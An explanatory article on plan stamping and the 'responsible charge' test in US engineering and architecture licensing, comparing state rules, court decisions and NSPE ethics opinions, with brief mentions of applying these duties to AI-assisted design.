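# Plan stamping: engineers and architects who seal designs they did not supervise, and what the record suggests for AI-generated designs

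## What an engineer's seal certifies and what counts as plan stamping

Plan stamping is the practice of putting a professional seal on drawings that the engineer or architect neither prepared nor supervised. In the United States, each state has licensing boards that license and discipline its engineers and architects. Each licensee has a seal (or stamp), a small mark with the holder's name and licence number. By sealing, signing and dating the sheets of a finished design, the licensee takes professional responsibility for the work. Plan stamping is an offence even when the drawings are sound, because the licensee did not supervise their preparation.

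In *Seals and Signatures Evidence of Responsible Charge by Design Professionals Part 4*, the engineer O'Beirne (2025) describes the seal and signature as the main way to show who was in responsible charge of a design, and therefore who carries the risk. Responsible charge is the degree of personal control a licensee must have had over engineering decisions before sealing the design. Architects' rules use the term responsible control.

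### One house, from designer to permit

In Downey, a city in Los Angeles County, California, a homeowner can legally hire a designer with no licence of any kind for some houses. The city tells applicants that an unlicensed person may draw a single-family wood-frame house of up to two storeys and a basement, as long as the house is no more than 25 feet high and no span between bearing walls exceeds 25 feet.

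Suppose the owner also wants a very wide garage door under the bedrooms, and the design needs a steel frame around the opening to keep the front wall standing in an earthquake. The exemption covers conventional wood framing, which does not include steel frames. The building official must therefore require plans for that portion of the house from a licensed engineer or architect, or from someone working under one, and the licensee must stamp and sign them. The designer can still prepare the plans for the rest of the house.

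According to the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Guide to Engineering & Land Surveying for City and County Officials*, an engineer's seal must contain the engineer's name, licence number and branch of engineering. The engineer seals and signs every sheet of the final plans and the title page of the calculations, and writes the date next to the signature. Drafts need no seal, only the engineer's name and number and a note such as "for plan check only". The seal therefore shows that the design is finished and who is answerable for it.

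Because this engineer has designed only part of the house, the documents must show exactly which part, but the engineer still can't ignore the rest. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Professional Engineering Guidance Document* (2026), which has no legal force, gives the board's opinion that an engineer responsible for a single beam must also see to the connections and the load path, the route forces take through the structure to the ground.

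The drawings then go to the building department, the local authority that reviews plans and issues permits. Its staff look for the seals and compare the drawings with the building code. California law requires the stamp and signature before a permit is issued, but not always at the first submission. An architect may first submit a signed statement that they are licensed, then stamp the drawings once the corrections are made. State law requires building officials to verify an architect's licence, but the state board only encourages them to verify an engineer's.

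How thoroughly a building department examines the engineering depends on who works there. In California, an unlicensed plan checker may compare a drawing with clear code requirements, but an engineer, or someone under an engineer's responsible charge, must do any check that calls for independent engineering judgment. In 2006, a county building official in Idaho wrote to the state board about the supporting calculations his office always requested from engineers. "We aren't qualified to review them," he wrote. One of his plan examiners held an engineering licence but did not do all the structural reviews. The office still wanted the calculations so it could see whether the engineer had used the right design criteria. It commonly found the correct criteria on the cover page but different factors in the calculations.

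The exchange took place in one county twenty years ago, but the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors republished it in January 2026, together with its advice that officials who lack the expertise for a thorough review should get help from someone who has it. An examiner in an office like that one would notice a missing seal on the garage frame and might notice a wrong design load, but could easily miss a column too thin for the load. The department issues the permit partly because an engineer has sealed the design, and some departments acknowledge this. The City of Long Beach, for example, tells applicants that its building bureau relies on the state licensing boards to ensure that design professionals are competent and licensed.

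### Licences, exempt work and the powers of boards

To get a licence, an engineering graduate usually has to pass an eight-hour examination in fundamentals, gain four years of progressively more responsible experience and pass a second eight-hour examination in their field, according to *The Professional Engineering Century* (McGuirt, 2007), a history in the magazine of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). An engineer without a licence may not work as a consultant, take responsible charge of engineering work or submit plans to a public authority for approval.

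Most American engineers do not have a licence. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Professional Regulation* reports more than 500,000 licensed engineers, about 28% of the country's 1.8 million. Exemptions probably explain much of the gap. In California, federal employees may practise without a licence, and so may mechanical and electrical engineers employed by a manufacturer, mining company or utility when they work on the company's own products and systems.

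Other exemptions depend on the building and vary widely. The Montana Department of Labor and Industry notes that the model building codes require a licensed designer only where state statutes do. In North Carolina, the projects that need no architect's seal include farm buildings closed to the public, new commercial buildings under 3,000 square feet and new commercial buildings that cost less than $300,000, according to the state's engineering board, NCBELS (2023). Owners there may also draw plans for their own buildings without an architect's seal, but the actual owner must draw and sign them (a minister cannot sign for a church). Idaho's board, by contrast, considers ownership immaterial for engineering work. An exemption may not bind the local official, who in Downey can demand a licensed designer for an otherwise exempt building that seems to pose an undue risk to the public.

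Licensing boards' powers are mostly limited to licences. According to the Maryland Department of Labor's *Complaint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the state's engineering board can subpoena witnesses and documents and impose sanctions ranging from a warning to the loss of a licence. It can refer a case to prosecutors but cannot impose criminal penalties, and it typically has no authority to make an engineer repay a client. According to the Arkansas Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Professional Surveyors' *Complaints/Disciplinary Actions* page, the board will not choose between the opinions of two licensees who have both met the standard of professional care, which limits its role in disputes about design quality. Hawaii's board has no investigators and leaves that work to a separate state office. None of these powers has a board member check the garage frame before the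 builder starts work, and a board will normally hear about the frame only if somebody complains.

### Wyoming, 1907

Engineering licensing in the United States began in Wyoming in 1907, in response to inaccurate maps. Anyone who wanted to irrigate land with state water had to apply for a permit and file a map of the streams, canals, reservoirs and fields involved. *The History of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying* (2020), published by the national council of licensing boards (NCEES), gives the fullest account. It quotes a letter written years later by Clarence Johnston, who became State Engineer in 1903. He recalled discovering that "lawyers, notaries, and others" drew the maps and signed them as engineers or surveyors, which left the state's records confused and inaccurate. Johnston and some colleagues drafted a bill to require registration, and the legislature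 passed it over the resistance of people who had done well without it. Within a few months, he wrote, there was "a most astonishing change" in the maps his office received.

McGuirt tells the same story, as does Todd (2017) in a history of Florida's board, though Todd adds that the Wyoming law and Louisiana's 1908 law regulated only certain areas of engineering. The Wyoming law certainly existed, since the state archives hold the State of Wyoming's *License Applications, 1907-1917*, numbered 4 to 409, which engineers and surveyors made under it. The evidence for the law's effect is weaker because it comes from Johnston, who had helped write the bill and then served as secretary of the new board until 1911. Other states passed their own laws over the next four decades, ending with Montana in 1947.

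Johnston was dealing with unqualified people who signed their own work. Plan stamping came later, and licensing made it possible. Once a public office requires a licensee's seal on certain drawings, an unlicensed designer who has already finished the drawings has a reason to look for a licensee willing to seal them.

### Plan stamping and the offences beside it

The Mississippi Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Surveyors' *Building Official's Guide to Engineering Requirements* (2026) covers freelance designers or drafters who apply for a permit with unsealed plans for a building that needs sealed ones. The board warns that such a project "may be ripe for the unlawful practice of plan stamping". The official should direct the owner to hire a licensed professional, who must then prepare the documents or have them prepared under the professional's own control and supervision.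 An engineer's letter approving the designer's plans is not a substitute. Engineers in Mississippi may seal a letter giving their opinion on whether someone else's plans comply with the code, because the letter is their own work, but they may not seal the plans themselves.

For a definition, the clearest text is the *Notice Regarding “Plan Stamping” & Consumer Resources* (2025) from the Hawaii Board of Professional Engineers, Architects, Surveyors, and Landscape Architects. The notice is informational and does not bind the board, but it quotes the state's administrative rules, which do have legal force. Those rules class plan stamping as misconduct and define it as "sealing, stamping, or certifying any document" that the licensee neither prepared nor supervised. They also define supervision, and a licensee can satisfy the definition in either of two ways:

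- The licensee directly controls and oversees the work, in person or through communication devices, and has detailed professional knowledge of it.
- The licensee substantially redrafts, redraws, redesigns or recalculates the plans and related documents.

In both cases the licensee must also be responsible for all the work within their own discipline.

For the garage frame, an engineer who directs the designer by video call and knows the details of the work would pass the first test. An engineer who receives finished drawings and works the frame out again would pass the second. An engineer who reads the finished drawings carefully, finds nothing wrong and seals them seems to pass neither.

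Sealing another person's plans after carefully reviewing but not redrawing them can be misconduct in Hawaii but proper practice in New York. New York lets a licensee seal certain documents prepared by others after a thorough review, supported by a written evaluation. The New York State Education Department's *Sealing and Signing of Work Prepared by Others* gives house plans bought through a magazine as one example.

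Four other offences can put an improper seal on the same sheet, and it helps to keep them apart from plan stamping.

The designer might forge the seal, for instance by copying it from an old drawing onto the new one, and the engineer named on it may not know. In Hawaii, using another person's seal as one's own falls under a criminal statute, separate from the misconduct rule on plan stamping.

The engineer might also have designed the frame personally but sealed it on a lapsed licence. That engineer supervised the work but had no authority to practise. In California, a document sealed while the engineer's licence was current needs no new seal if the licence expires before the local review, but later changes need an engineer with a current licence.

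A third engineer has a current licence in the wrong field. California does not allow mechanical engineers to sign civil engineering documents, and structures belong to civil engineering, so a mechanical engineer who seals the garage frame commits an offence even after drawing every line of it. (Civil engineers have more room, and may sign electrical or mechanical work that supplements their own.)

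Finally, a civil engineer with a current licence may design the frame badly and seal it. Because that engineer was fully in charge of the design, the possible charges are negligence or incompetence rather than plan stamping. Hawaii's statutes list both, along with misconduct, as grounds for discipline. The Maryland Department of Labor's *File a Complaint* page lists plan stamping separately from incompetence, unlicensed practice and misrepresentation.

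A single act can still count as several violations. The California Architects Board treats stamping documents prepared outside the architect's responsible control as aiding and abetting unlicensed practice. An engineer who plan-stamps a dangerous frame may also face charges over the frame.

The four related offences are also easier to check from the documents. An official can look up a lapsed licence on the board's online roster and read the engineer's branch off a California seal. A phone call to the engineer will usually expose a forgery, and a competent reviewer can recalculate a column. Plan stamping leaves only hints. The Mississippi Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Surveyors tells officials to be wary when the engineer is difficult to contact, or when a project's main contact is neither the sealing engineer nor someone from the engineer's office, though both can have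 innocent explanations. The board also wants the title block to identify, if only by initials, who drew the sheet and which engineer reviewed it, but anyone can type initials. The seal gives a name and number, with a signature and date, and these look the same whether the engineer supervised the work for a month or first saw the sheet a minute before sealing it.

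## Responsible charge: the test for who may seal a design

A proper seal and an improper one look alike, so a licensing board has to judge a seal by what the engineer did before applying it. The test is called responsible charge. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template that the national council of licensing boards offers to state legislatures, has the shortest definition, "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering or surveying work. Alabama's statute uses the same words.

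The short definition is enough for the easy cases. An engineer who has never spoken to the designer of a steel garage frame did not supervise the design. The definition is less useful when an engineer chose the frame's layout, left a drafter to work on it alone for three weeks and then checked the result. Longer definitions cover such cases with criteria such as who made the engineering decisions, when the engineer became involved, how well the engineer knew the work, whether the engineer can answer questions about it, and what records exist. Few definitions include all of these criteria, and they differ most on when the engineer must become involved.

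They also differ in legal force. State statutes and board rules bind licensees, while the NCEES models bind nobody until a state adopts them. O'Beirne (2024), in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, knows of no state that has adopted them in full. NSPE is a private body, so its position statement is only an opinion, though an influential one.

### Control over the engineering decisions

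Section 6703 of the California Business and Professions Code defines responsible charge as independent control and direction of the investigation or design, through "initiative, skill, and independent judgment", or direct engineering control of the project. The California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (2023) make this easier to check by requiring the engineer either to make the engineering decisions or to review and approve them. This requirement covers decisions that could create a hazard to life, health, property or public welfare, such as which alternatives to investigate, which design standards and materials to use, and how to test the finished work. When somebody else supplies a design criterion or a technical recommendation, the engineer must decide whether it applies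 before using it.

An engineer in charge of the garage frame can therefore let an assistant draw it and propose a column size. The engineer still has to approve that size and the earlier choice to brace the wall with a steel frame rather than some other way.

The Florida Administrative Code's definition is very similar but stricter in two places. The engineer must judge the qualifications of the people who make recommendations as well as the recommendations themselves. Standard details, such as those in a design manual or a state transport department's catalogue, also need a reasonable analysis before they go into the drawings. Florida equates the engineer in responsible charge with the engineer of record, whose seal covers the overall design.

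Neither state considers an engineer's rank when deciding who is in responsible charge. Managing other engineers does not qualify unless the manager also exercises independent engineering judgment, and administrative duties such as personnel management have no bearing. A chief engineer who can hire and fire the whole design team might not be in responsible charge of any of its drawings. Financial liability is also irrelevant, so a firm cannot put an engineer in responsible charge by promising to pay for any mistakes.

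The engineer must also use their authority over the design. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) require that the licensee has the authority to make necessary changes to the final documents "and does" make them. Oregon Administrative Rules define responsible charge as supervision and control. To prove it, the engineer must have done substantially all of the activities the rules list, which include setting the method of work, establishing quality controls, communicating with clients and correcting errors.

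The NCEES rule contains another condition that looks administrative but matters a good deal for plan stamping. The client must make the request directly to the licensee or to someone in the licensee's firm. A homeowner who hired an unlicensed designer has asked the wrong person, and an engineer who later receives the drawings cannot cure that by reading them carefully. (The designer might claim to be the client, but would still have to get past the other conditions.)

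### When the engineer must be involved

NSPE's *Responsible Charge* statement sets the strictest requirement on timing. The engineer must be actively engaged "from conception to completion", and reviewing documents after they are prepared does not count if the engineer had no part in developing the design. The society adopted the statement (Position Statement 10-1778) in January 2017 and last revised it in September 2019, according to the *Responsible Charge* (2017) record. The record gives a sunset date of September 2022, but the society still publishes the same wording.

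The NCEES rule is a little looser. The licensee must supervise the preparation of the documents, have input before they are complete, and review the final version. An engineer who joined a project halfway through could meet those conditions without having been involved at its conception. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists thirteen motions from the committee that maintains the model texts, and none would change the definition or this rule.

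North Carolina amended its rule, 56.0701, effective May 2024. The board's lawyer explains the change in Tripp (2024), *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*. The licensee must have and exercise the authority to review, change, reject or approve both the work in progress and the final product, and must do so "throughout the development of the work", which excludes an engineer who becomes involved only at the end.

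California and Florida use a different deadline, requiring the engineer to approve a decision before it is implemented. Neither definition specifies when implementation happens. It could be when a drafter adds the decision to the drawings, or when a contractor orders the steel. Under the second reading, an engineer who first saw the finished drawings would still be in time to approve it.

Florida's wording favours involvement while the design is under way, because the engineer reviews "proposed decisions" and must be able to review the design at any time during its development. California's wording is less clear. The statute requires control of the design, and under the board's rule the engineer is tested on decisions made while participating in the project. Both point towards involvement during the design work, but an engineer who joined late could cite the phrase "reviews and approves"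 in their defence.

### Knowledge, and the questions that test it

A board investigating a seal did not see the design being made, so California and Florida ask whether the engineer can answer questions about it. In California the questioners must be competent engineers licensed in the relevant branch, and they may ask about design criteria, methods of analysis, materials or the cost of alternatives. The answers need only show that the engineer made or approved the design decisions and knew the project well enough to do so. The engineer does not have to defend the decisions as if in a lawsuit.

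For the garage frame, the questions might be what earthquake force the engineer assumed and how the load from the bedroom wall reaches the foundation. Someone who directed the design should find these easy, but so might someone who spent a weekend studying the finished sheets. Good technical answers show competence and familiarity with the design, but they are weaker evidence that the engineer controlled it while it was being made. That is presumably why both states also expect the engineer to explain how much control they had and how they used it. A question about which other column sizes the engineer considered, and when, is harder to prepare for.

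Florida also requires the engineer to know the technical abilities of the staff doing the work and to be satisfied that those abilities are sufficient. North Carolina's rule has no such clause, but it requires "full professional knowledge" of the work and personal awareness of its scope, limitations and special requirements.

Tripp adds an informal test of ten questions, which a former member of the North Carolina board first published in its newsletter in 2016. Several concern whether the engineer trained the staff, knows their capabilities and methods, and can reach them easily. Others concern whether the engineer set the criteria, was involved from start to finish, and spent enough time during the work to understand the details. The list is guidance on applying the rule and has no pass mark, so an engineer could presumably answer no to the question on training and still be in responsible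 charge.

### Records and the burden of proof

North Carolina's amended rule puts the burden of demonstrating responsible charge on the licensee, who must maintain the calculations, drawings, specifications and other documents associated with the work. In Evans (2026), *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a slide presentation by the board's assistant executive director, the message to licensees is that the burden "lies with you!" (The same slides apply these duties to work done with artificial intelligence.)

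Under the old rule, a licensee could exercise responsible charge only over employees, and the definition included business matters such as client contacts and financial control. An engineer who hired a freelance designer for the garage frame could not have sealed the designer's work. Since May 2024, the engineer can seal it if they supervise the work properly and have records to show it. In Tripp's view, the amendment increased licensees' responsibilities, because an engineer can no longer satisfy the test merely by putting people on the payroll. Eben, a construction lawyer, suggests in *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed* that other boards may copy the amendment, but names none that has.

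The NCEES rule also requires the licensee to have "met and documented" its conditions, but it does not specify which documents. California's definition has no record-keeping clause, though dated drafts would still help an engineer under investigation there. An early sketch with the engineer's corrections is better evidence than a clean final sheet, because it shows that the engineer was involved while the design could still change.

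### Responsible control for architects

NCARB, the council of architects' licensing boards, has its own model law. As O'Beirne quotes it, responsible control is responsibility for exercising "the ultimate authority over" the design and technical decisions, together with the knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate and integrate them. The definition allows for delegation, which suits a profession that coordinates many specialists. An architect who seals a document represents that they were in responsible control of its content "during its preparation", a timing requirement similar to that in the stricter engineering texts.

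Alabama's statute for architects, reproduced in the American Bar Association's *50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018), also requires control and detailed knowledge during preparation. The amount required is what registered architects ordinarily exercise when they apply the required standard of care. This makes the test flexible, but if most architects began to supervise less, an architect accused of supervising too little could cite common practice as a defense.

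O'Beirne finds NCARB's text rather thin and prefers Virginia's, which covers both architects and engineers. Virginia requires the professional to critically examine the work of employees, consultants and subcontractors both during and after its preparation. An architect there could not skip either review by doing the other one well.

### Involvement rules and review rules

Most of these texts are involvement rules, which require the licensee to have directed the work while it was being designed. Some states have a review rule, under which a sufficiently thorough review of finished work can justify a seal. These review rules differ in whose work they cover.

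| State | Whose finished work the clause covers | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Anyone's, apart from the licensee's own and that of directly supervised employees | Prepare, seal and keep a thorough written evaluation |
| Utah | Engineers and architects licensed in any state, and people exempt from licensing | Review the work thoroughly and make necessary corrections before submitting it |
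| Alabama | Another licensed engineer or land surveyor | Review in enough depth to coordinate the documents fully and take responsibility for them |
| New Mexico | No particular author | Direct, control and supervise the work so that a licensee critically examines it |

New York's is the broadest. The regulation does not require the author of the documents to have a licence of any kind.

Utah's statute, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, is narrower. It allows a Utah engineer to review and seal drawings by an engineer from Ohio, or by someone whom the law allows to design that building without a licence. It has no such provision for someone who needed a licence and did not have one. If designing the garage frame requires an engineer, a Utah engineer could seal an unlicensed designer's frame only if they had supervised the designer.

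Alabama's review clause covers only documents by another licensed engineer or surveyor, and it still appeared in the February 2024 text of the Alabama Administrative Code's *Seal On Documents* rule. The clause is in tension with the rest of that rule, which allows a seal only on work under the licensee's responsible charge and lists the four NCEES conditions for that, including supervision and input before completion. The Alabama Administrative Code's *Definitions* (2025) add that the licensee must have made decisions on technical matters. A careful engineer would probably read the clause as covering the coordination of sheets by several licensed engineers, and would not rely on it to seal a stranger's finished design.

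New Mexico's definition combines supervision and examination. Counsel Stack's *Engineering and Surveying Practice Act* makes the licensee responsible for directing, controlling and supervising the work, to ensure that a licensee has "critically examined and evaluated" the product. Because supervision is the means of ensuring that examination, a licensee who relied on a thorough examination alone would meet only part of the definition.

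O'Beirne also quotes *State Board of Architects v. Clark* (1997), in which a Maryland court concluded that an architect who approves a document after reviewing it may stamp it. The state's Architects Act referred to the architect "who prepared or approved" a document. O'Beirne advises architects to check the current law before relying on a decision that old.

### *Reilly v. Board of Regents*

FindLaw's text of *Reilly v. Board of Regents*, a 1998 decision of a state appeals court, quotes New York's regulation on written evaluations and shows what happens when the paperwork is missing. The evaluation must deal with the professional services that the documents represent, including the drawings, specifications, reports, design calculations and references to codes and standards. It must also identify:

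- the project and the documents under review
- where the documents came from
- the person or organisation for whom the licensee made the evaluation
- the date of the evaluation

The licensee signs and seals the evaluation itself and keeps it for at least six years.

Thomas Reilly, a licensed engineer, reviewed, signed and sealed two sets of renovation drawings that another person had prepared for a building in Huntington, Suffolk County. The sets were dated April 20 and June 3, 1991. Reilly admitted that he had prepared only one evaluation. It was dated April 13, a week before the earlier set, lacked his seal, and did not clearly identify the person or organisation he had made it for.

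A hearing panel found that he had broken the regulation and recommended a $1,000 fine and a year's probation with a required ethics course. The Board of Regents, the state body that had brought the charges, adopted the findings and the penalty.

Reilly argued that nobody was going to build from these plans. He said they were meant only to get a permit application rejected, so that the applicant could seek a variance from a state review board. The panel heard extensive testimony on this defence and did not accept it. The court saw no reason to overturn the panel's finding, partly because nothing in the plans showed that their purpose was limited. It also rejected his complaint that the penalty was disproportionate.

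The court only had to decide whether substantial evidence supported the finding, which was not difficult because there was one evaluation for two sets of drawings. Nobody had to prove that the renovation was dangerous or that Reilly had read the plans carelessly. He was also not charged with being absent from the design process, which would have been the main issue under an involvement rule.

This makes a written-evaluation rule fairly easy to enforce against people who ignore it, since an investigator can ask to see the evaluation. It is less clear how the rule would catch a reviewer who only glanced at the drawings but wrote a long evaluation. The regulation requires a "thorough" evaluation, and *Reilly* did not have to decide how thorough it must be.

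### The case for each rule

The best argument for requiring involvement is that a finished drawing shows the option someone chose but usually omits the ones they rejected. California and Florida both put selecting and comparing alternatives first in their lists of engineering decisions. An engineer who first sees the garage frame on a finished sheet can confirm that the columns are strong enough, but is less likely to ask whether the opening should be so wide. By then the owner has paid for the drawings, and everyone wants them approved.

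The engineer's involvement also protects the licence requirement. If a final check were always enough, an unlicensed designer could take on the client, make all the decisions and then buy an engineer's approval. Under Alabama's definition of responsible charge, the client must be able to reasonably presume that the engineer they hired is the one providing the service.

The objection to an involvement rule is that it can favour an engineer who attended every meeting but contributed only a few vague remarks over one who had no involvement in the design but recalculated every beam once it was finished. The second engineer may know far more about whether the building will stand up, which makes this an awkward result for a public safety rule. The rule can also be expensive, because an owner who already has good plans may have to pay an engineer to redo much of the work.

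A review rule avoids that waste. It works for existing designs, such as stock house plans or an out-of-state engineer's plans for a building, and it focuses the licensee on the documents the builder will use. New York's version also creates a file that investigators can use.

A busy reviewer can cut a review short, because a word like "thorough" leaves a lot of room and the time saved can go to other paid work. O'Beirne recalls an online post by the principal of an architecture firm who claimed to be in responsible charge of all the firm's projects and sealed between five and ten of them a week. O'Beirne doubts that anyone could do this properly, and warns that time sheets may end up as evidence of how long such reviews took. This is a single post recalled from memory, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

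The objection to after-the-fact review is much stronger when the original designer was unlicensed. If a rule allows review only of other licensees' work, a qualified person has already made the design decisions, and the reviewer provides a second check. New York's regulation allows review of an unlicensed designer's work, so the reviewer may be the only qualified person who ever looks at it. Utah's exemption clause can have the same result, but only for work that the state already lets unlicensed people design.

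### Four arrangements under both rules

The two rules lead to the same result in most ordinary cases. The four cases below are hypothetical, and their answers are based on the texts above because no board has ruled on these exact facts.

**Early direction with monthly checks.** An engineer takes on a small office building, sets the loads, chooses the structural system and gives the drafting to an unlicensed employee. The engineer checks progress once a month for four months and reviews the final set. This can satisfy an involvement rule because the client came to the engineer, who had input before completion and reviewed the result, as the NCEES conditions require. The weak point is the time between checks. If the employee chose the connections in week two and the engineer examined and approved them in week four, before the design depended on them, the arrangement should satisfy the California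 and Florida rules. If the employee kept making important decisions that the engineer never discussed, the monthly checks would not help much.

The answer is similar in states with review rules, because they also allow a seal on supervised work. Utah permits a seal on drawings by an employee or drafter under a licensee's supervision. In New York, the engineer needs no written evaluation if the monthly checks amount to direct supervision. Otherwise, the engineer can write an evaluation and seal the plans on that basis.

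The rules disagree on whether an engineer may seal a finished design after fully recalculating it. In this case, an engineer receives complete structural drawings from an unlicensed designer, independently works out every load and member, corrects two beams and seals the set. This fails under the NSPE statement and the NCEES conditions because the engineer had no input before the drawings were complete. It also fails under North Carolina's rule because the engineer had no control over the work in progress. Separate rules for successor engineers can permit the seal in some cases, but a good recalculation is not enough by itself. The result in California is arguable for the reasons above, and Hawaii's definition of supervision expressly accepts recalculation.

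Sealing an unlicensed designer's drawings after a thorough check, without having supervised the work, is lawful in one state and possibly misconduct in another. In New York, the engineer may seal the drawings after preparing a proper written evaluation. In Utah, the engineer's right to seal them depends on whether the designer was exempt from licensing for that building. Alabama's review clause does not apply because the designer is not a licensee. In New Mexico, the check clearly meets the requirement of critical examination but not the requirement of direction and supervision.

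An engineer who spends ten minutes on the same finished drawings, sees nothing odd and seals them fails the test everywhere. The engineer did not control the design, and ten minutes is too short for a thorough review of a building's structure. An experienced engineer might be better at spotting an obvious mistake but would still fail. Here the rules differ only in what an investigator would ask for, which is evidence of participation in one state and the written evaluation in another.

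When one engineer supervises forty drafters in other cities by video call and shared files, the distance alone does not disqualify the engineer from sealing their work. The NCEES rule applies the same conditions to remote and local work, and California allows approval through communication devices. Florida lets an absent engineer make decisions if the engineer is available electronically within a reasonable time.

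Physical offices can still matter for other reasons. According to the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *The Standard* (2025), a firm needs a resident licensee exercising direct control and personal supervision in each separate office that offers or performs engineering. A home office does not count as a branch unless the firm, for example, advertises it or puts its address on final drawings, so forty drafters at home would be easier to arrange than forty in a branch. In June 2026 the Alabama Board (2026) considered an engineer who supervised day-to-day work through Microsoft Teams and attended weekly meetings at the corporate office. The board resolved that the engineer must meet its policy to become the firm's managing agent, the licensee with overall supervision of its technical staff. The motion did not settle whether the engineer could seal drawings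 supervised in this way.

The main difficulty is the number of drafters, which none of these definitions limits. In a forty-hour week, the engineer could give each of the forty drafters one hour, which would leave no time for clients or calculations. An hour each might be enough if all forty are detailing one large building from decisions the engineer has already made. But if each is designing a different house, the engineer would have to know forty sets of requirements, approve the important decisions in all of them and, in Florida, know the abilities of forty people.

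A rule that allows sealing after review would help the engineer only a little. In New York the engineer could evaluate each finished set in writing, but forty thorough evaluations also take time. Utah's review clause would not cover unlicensed drafters doing work that needs a licence, so the engineer would have to actually supervise them. The engineer could hire licensed engineers to lead smaller teams. Utah's statute seems to allow this, because a principal of the firm may seal work that another licensee supervised if the principal assumes responsibility for it. In California the principal would still have to exercise independent engineering judgment over the work.

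## Sealing the work of subordinates in a large firm

An engineer with forty drafters is an extreme version of a common arrangement. According to O'Beirne, many firms, especially small ones, let only one or a few senior people take responsible charge. The surveyor Joel Leininger, in *Is Responsible Charge Obsolete?* (The American Surveyor, 2004), describes large firms in which one or two licensees seal everything. He suggests this may be because insurance policies cover only named people, or because managers want clients to deal with the principals. When such a firm takes on more projects, the same one or two people have more drawings to seal.

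The Board of Ethical Review, a panel of licensed engineers within NSPE, has considered this problem repeatedly since 1964. It applies the society's code of ethics to questions from engineers, officials and the public. Its opinions are advisory, so an opinion that a seal was unethical is not a licensing board's finding of misconduct and does not revoke anyone's licence. According to the note at the end of NSPE's *Signing/Sealing Documents Following Company Reorganization* (1997), the facts may be real or hypothetical, and a published opinion may omit some of them. The cases are evidence of what senior engineers considered proper, but not of how often anyone broke the rules or what happened to those who did.

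### Signing for an absent superior

NSPE's *Signature of Responsible Engineer on Plans* (Case 64-7) concerns permits rather than designs. A state health department approved plans for water supply and sewage works. Every approval carried the district engineer's signature, but an assistant, also a licensed engineer, did the great majority of the reviews. When the district engineer was away, office policy required the assistant to review the plans and sign the district engineer's name, and the district engineer never saw those plans.

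The panel did not object to superiors signing for work done under their supervision, because it assumed that such a superior "is familiar with and has checked the work involved". If an assistant made the decision alone, only that assistant could sign. The department could still print the district engineer's name on the approval, as long as the assistant's name and signature followed it. Readers would then know who held the authority and who had made the judgment. The panel concluded that it was unethical to sign another engineer's name, or to permit or require anyone to do so.

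So the assistant could keep approving plans without supervision, but could not hide the lack of it. The panel did not ask the harder question for a busy office, how closely the district engineer checked the approvals he signed himself.

The opinion is now mostly of historical interest. It relied on code sections that no longer exist, and NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* page warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid. The practice may continue, though. Colleagues have told O'Beirne of an engineer who, during a long absence, had unlicensed staff apply the engineer's seal and electronic signature.

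### The chief engineer with too many projects

In Case 86-2, NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer*, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans by registered engineers who did not seal their own work, and sometimes plans by unregistered graduate engineers. He had too many projects to check each design in detail, but he thought sealing the plans was legal and ethical because he trusted the people he had hired.

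The chief engineer helped establish the concept and design requirements, reviewed elements of each design as it progressed, and answered technical questions. An engineer in this role would have made, or at least discussed, the decision to brace a garage wall with a steel frame, but might never have looked at the size of the columns.

The code prohibits engineers from sealing any plan "not prepared under their direction and control", and the panel looked up "direction" and "control" in a 1981 Webster's dictionary. It decided that the two words together "would suggest" that engineers must perform every task in preparing a plan before sealing it. Both dictionary definitions are about guiding and managing, so neither supports that reading. The panel then quoted the national model law's short definition of responsible charge, which also allows for someone else doing the work.

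In the rest of the opinion, the panel accepted that large firms need a chief engineer who manages. It said that person should help set the concept and requirements, review the design as it develops, and be available for questions. The chief engineer in the case was already doing almost exactly this. The panel's solution was to have the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment seal it themselves. Registered engineers would also have to supervise the unregistered graduates directly and seal their work.

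The panel concluded that it was unethical for the chief engineer to seal plans that he had not prepared, "or which he has not checked and reviewed in detail". The "or" can be read two ways. If an engineer must either prepare the plans or check them in detail, a detailed check is enough. If an engineer must do both, no engineer could seal a drafter's work, however carefully they had checked it. The sentence about performing all the tasks made the second reading hard to dismiss.

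### The retreat in 1990

Many engineers objected that the opinion contradicted normal practice and would put a large number of them in breach of the code. The panel responded in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, which was nominally about computer-aided drafting and design (CADD). One engineer had sealed documents he prepared on a CADD system. Another had sealed documents that others prepared on such a system under his direction and control.

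The panel regarded computer drafting alone as just a better way to draw. It worried more about software that also helped with design, and it expected artificial intelligence to come next. Its concern was that an engineer might use design software as a "crutch or substitute for judgement", accepting a solution without fully understanding it because the system had produced good results before. The chief engineer in Case 86-2 had relied on similar confidence in people.

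After this warning, the panel relaxed its earlier opinion. It wrote that the code must not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard" and must reflect generally prevailing practice. If it were deciding Case 86-2 again, it would allow the chief engineer to seal plans prepared by others if he had checked and reviewed them "in some detail". The panel called this a clarification rather than a reversal, and on that basis found that both CADD users had acted ethically. It added that the engineer must be competent, take full responsibility, and carefully direct, control and review the work.

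Whether this was only a clarification depends on how one reads the 1986 conclusion. If a detailed check was always enough, the panel only changed "in detail" to "in some detail". If the engineer also had to prepare the plans, the panel dropped half of the test. The panel did not say whether the original chief engineer would now pass. He had said that detailed checks were impossible, and the panel did not discuss whether his reviews along the way counted as "some detail".

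### Technicians on site and in another department

A year later, in Case 91-8, NSPE published the panel's opinion on an engineer whose firm investigated sites for a major fuel company. Technicians visited the sites without an engineer, took samples and photographs, and drafted preliminary reports. The engineer then reviewed the material carefully and certified that the evaluations followed engineering principles.

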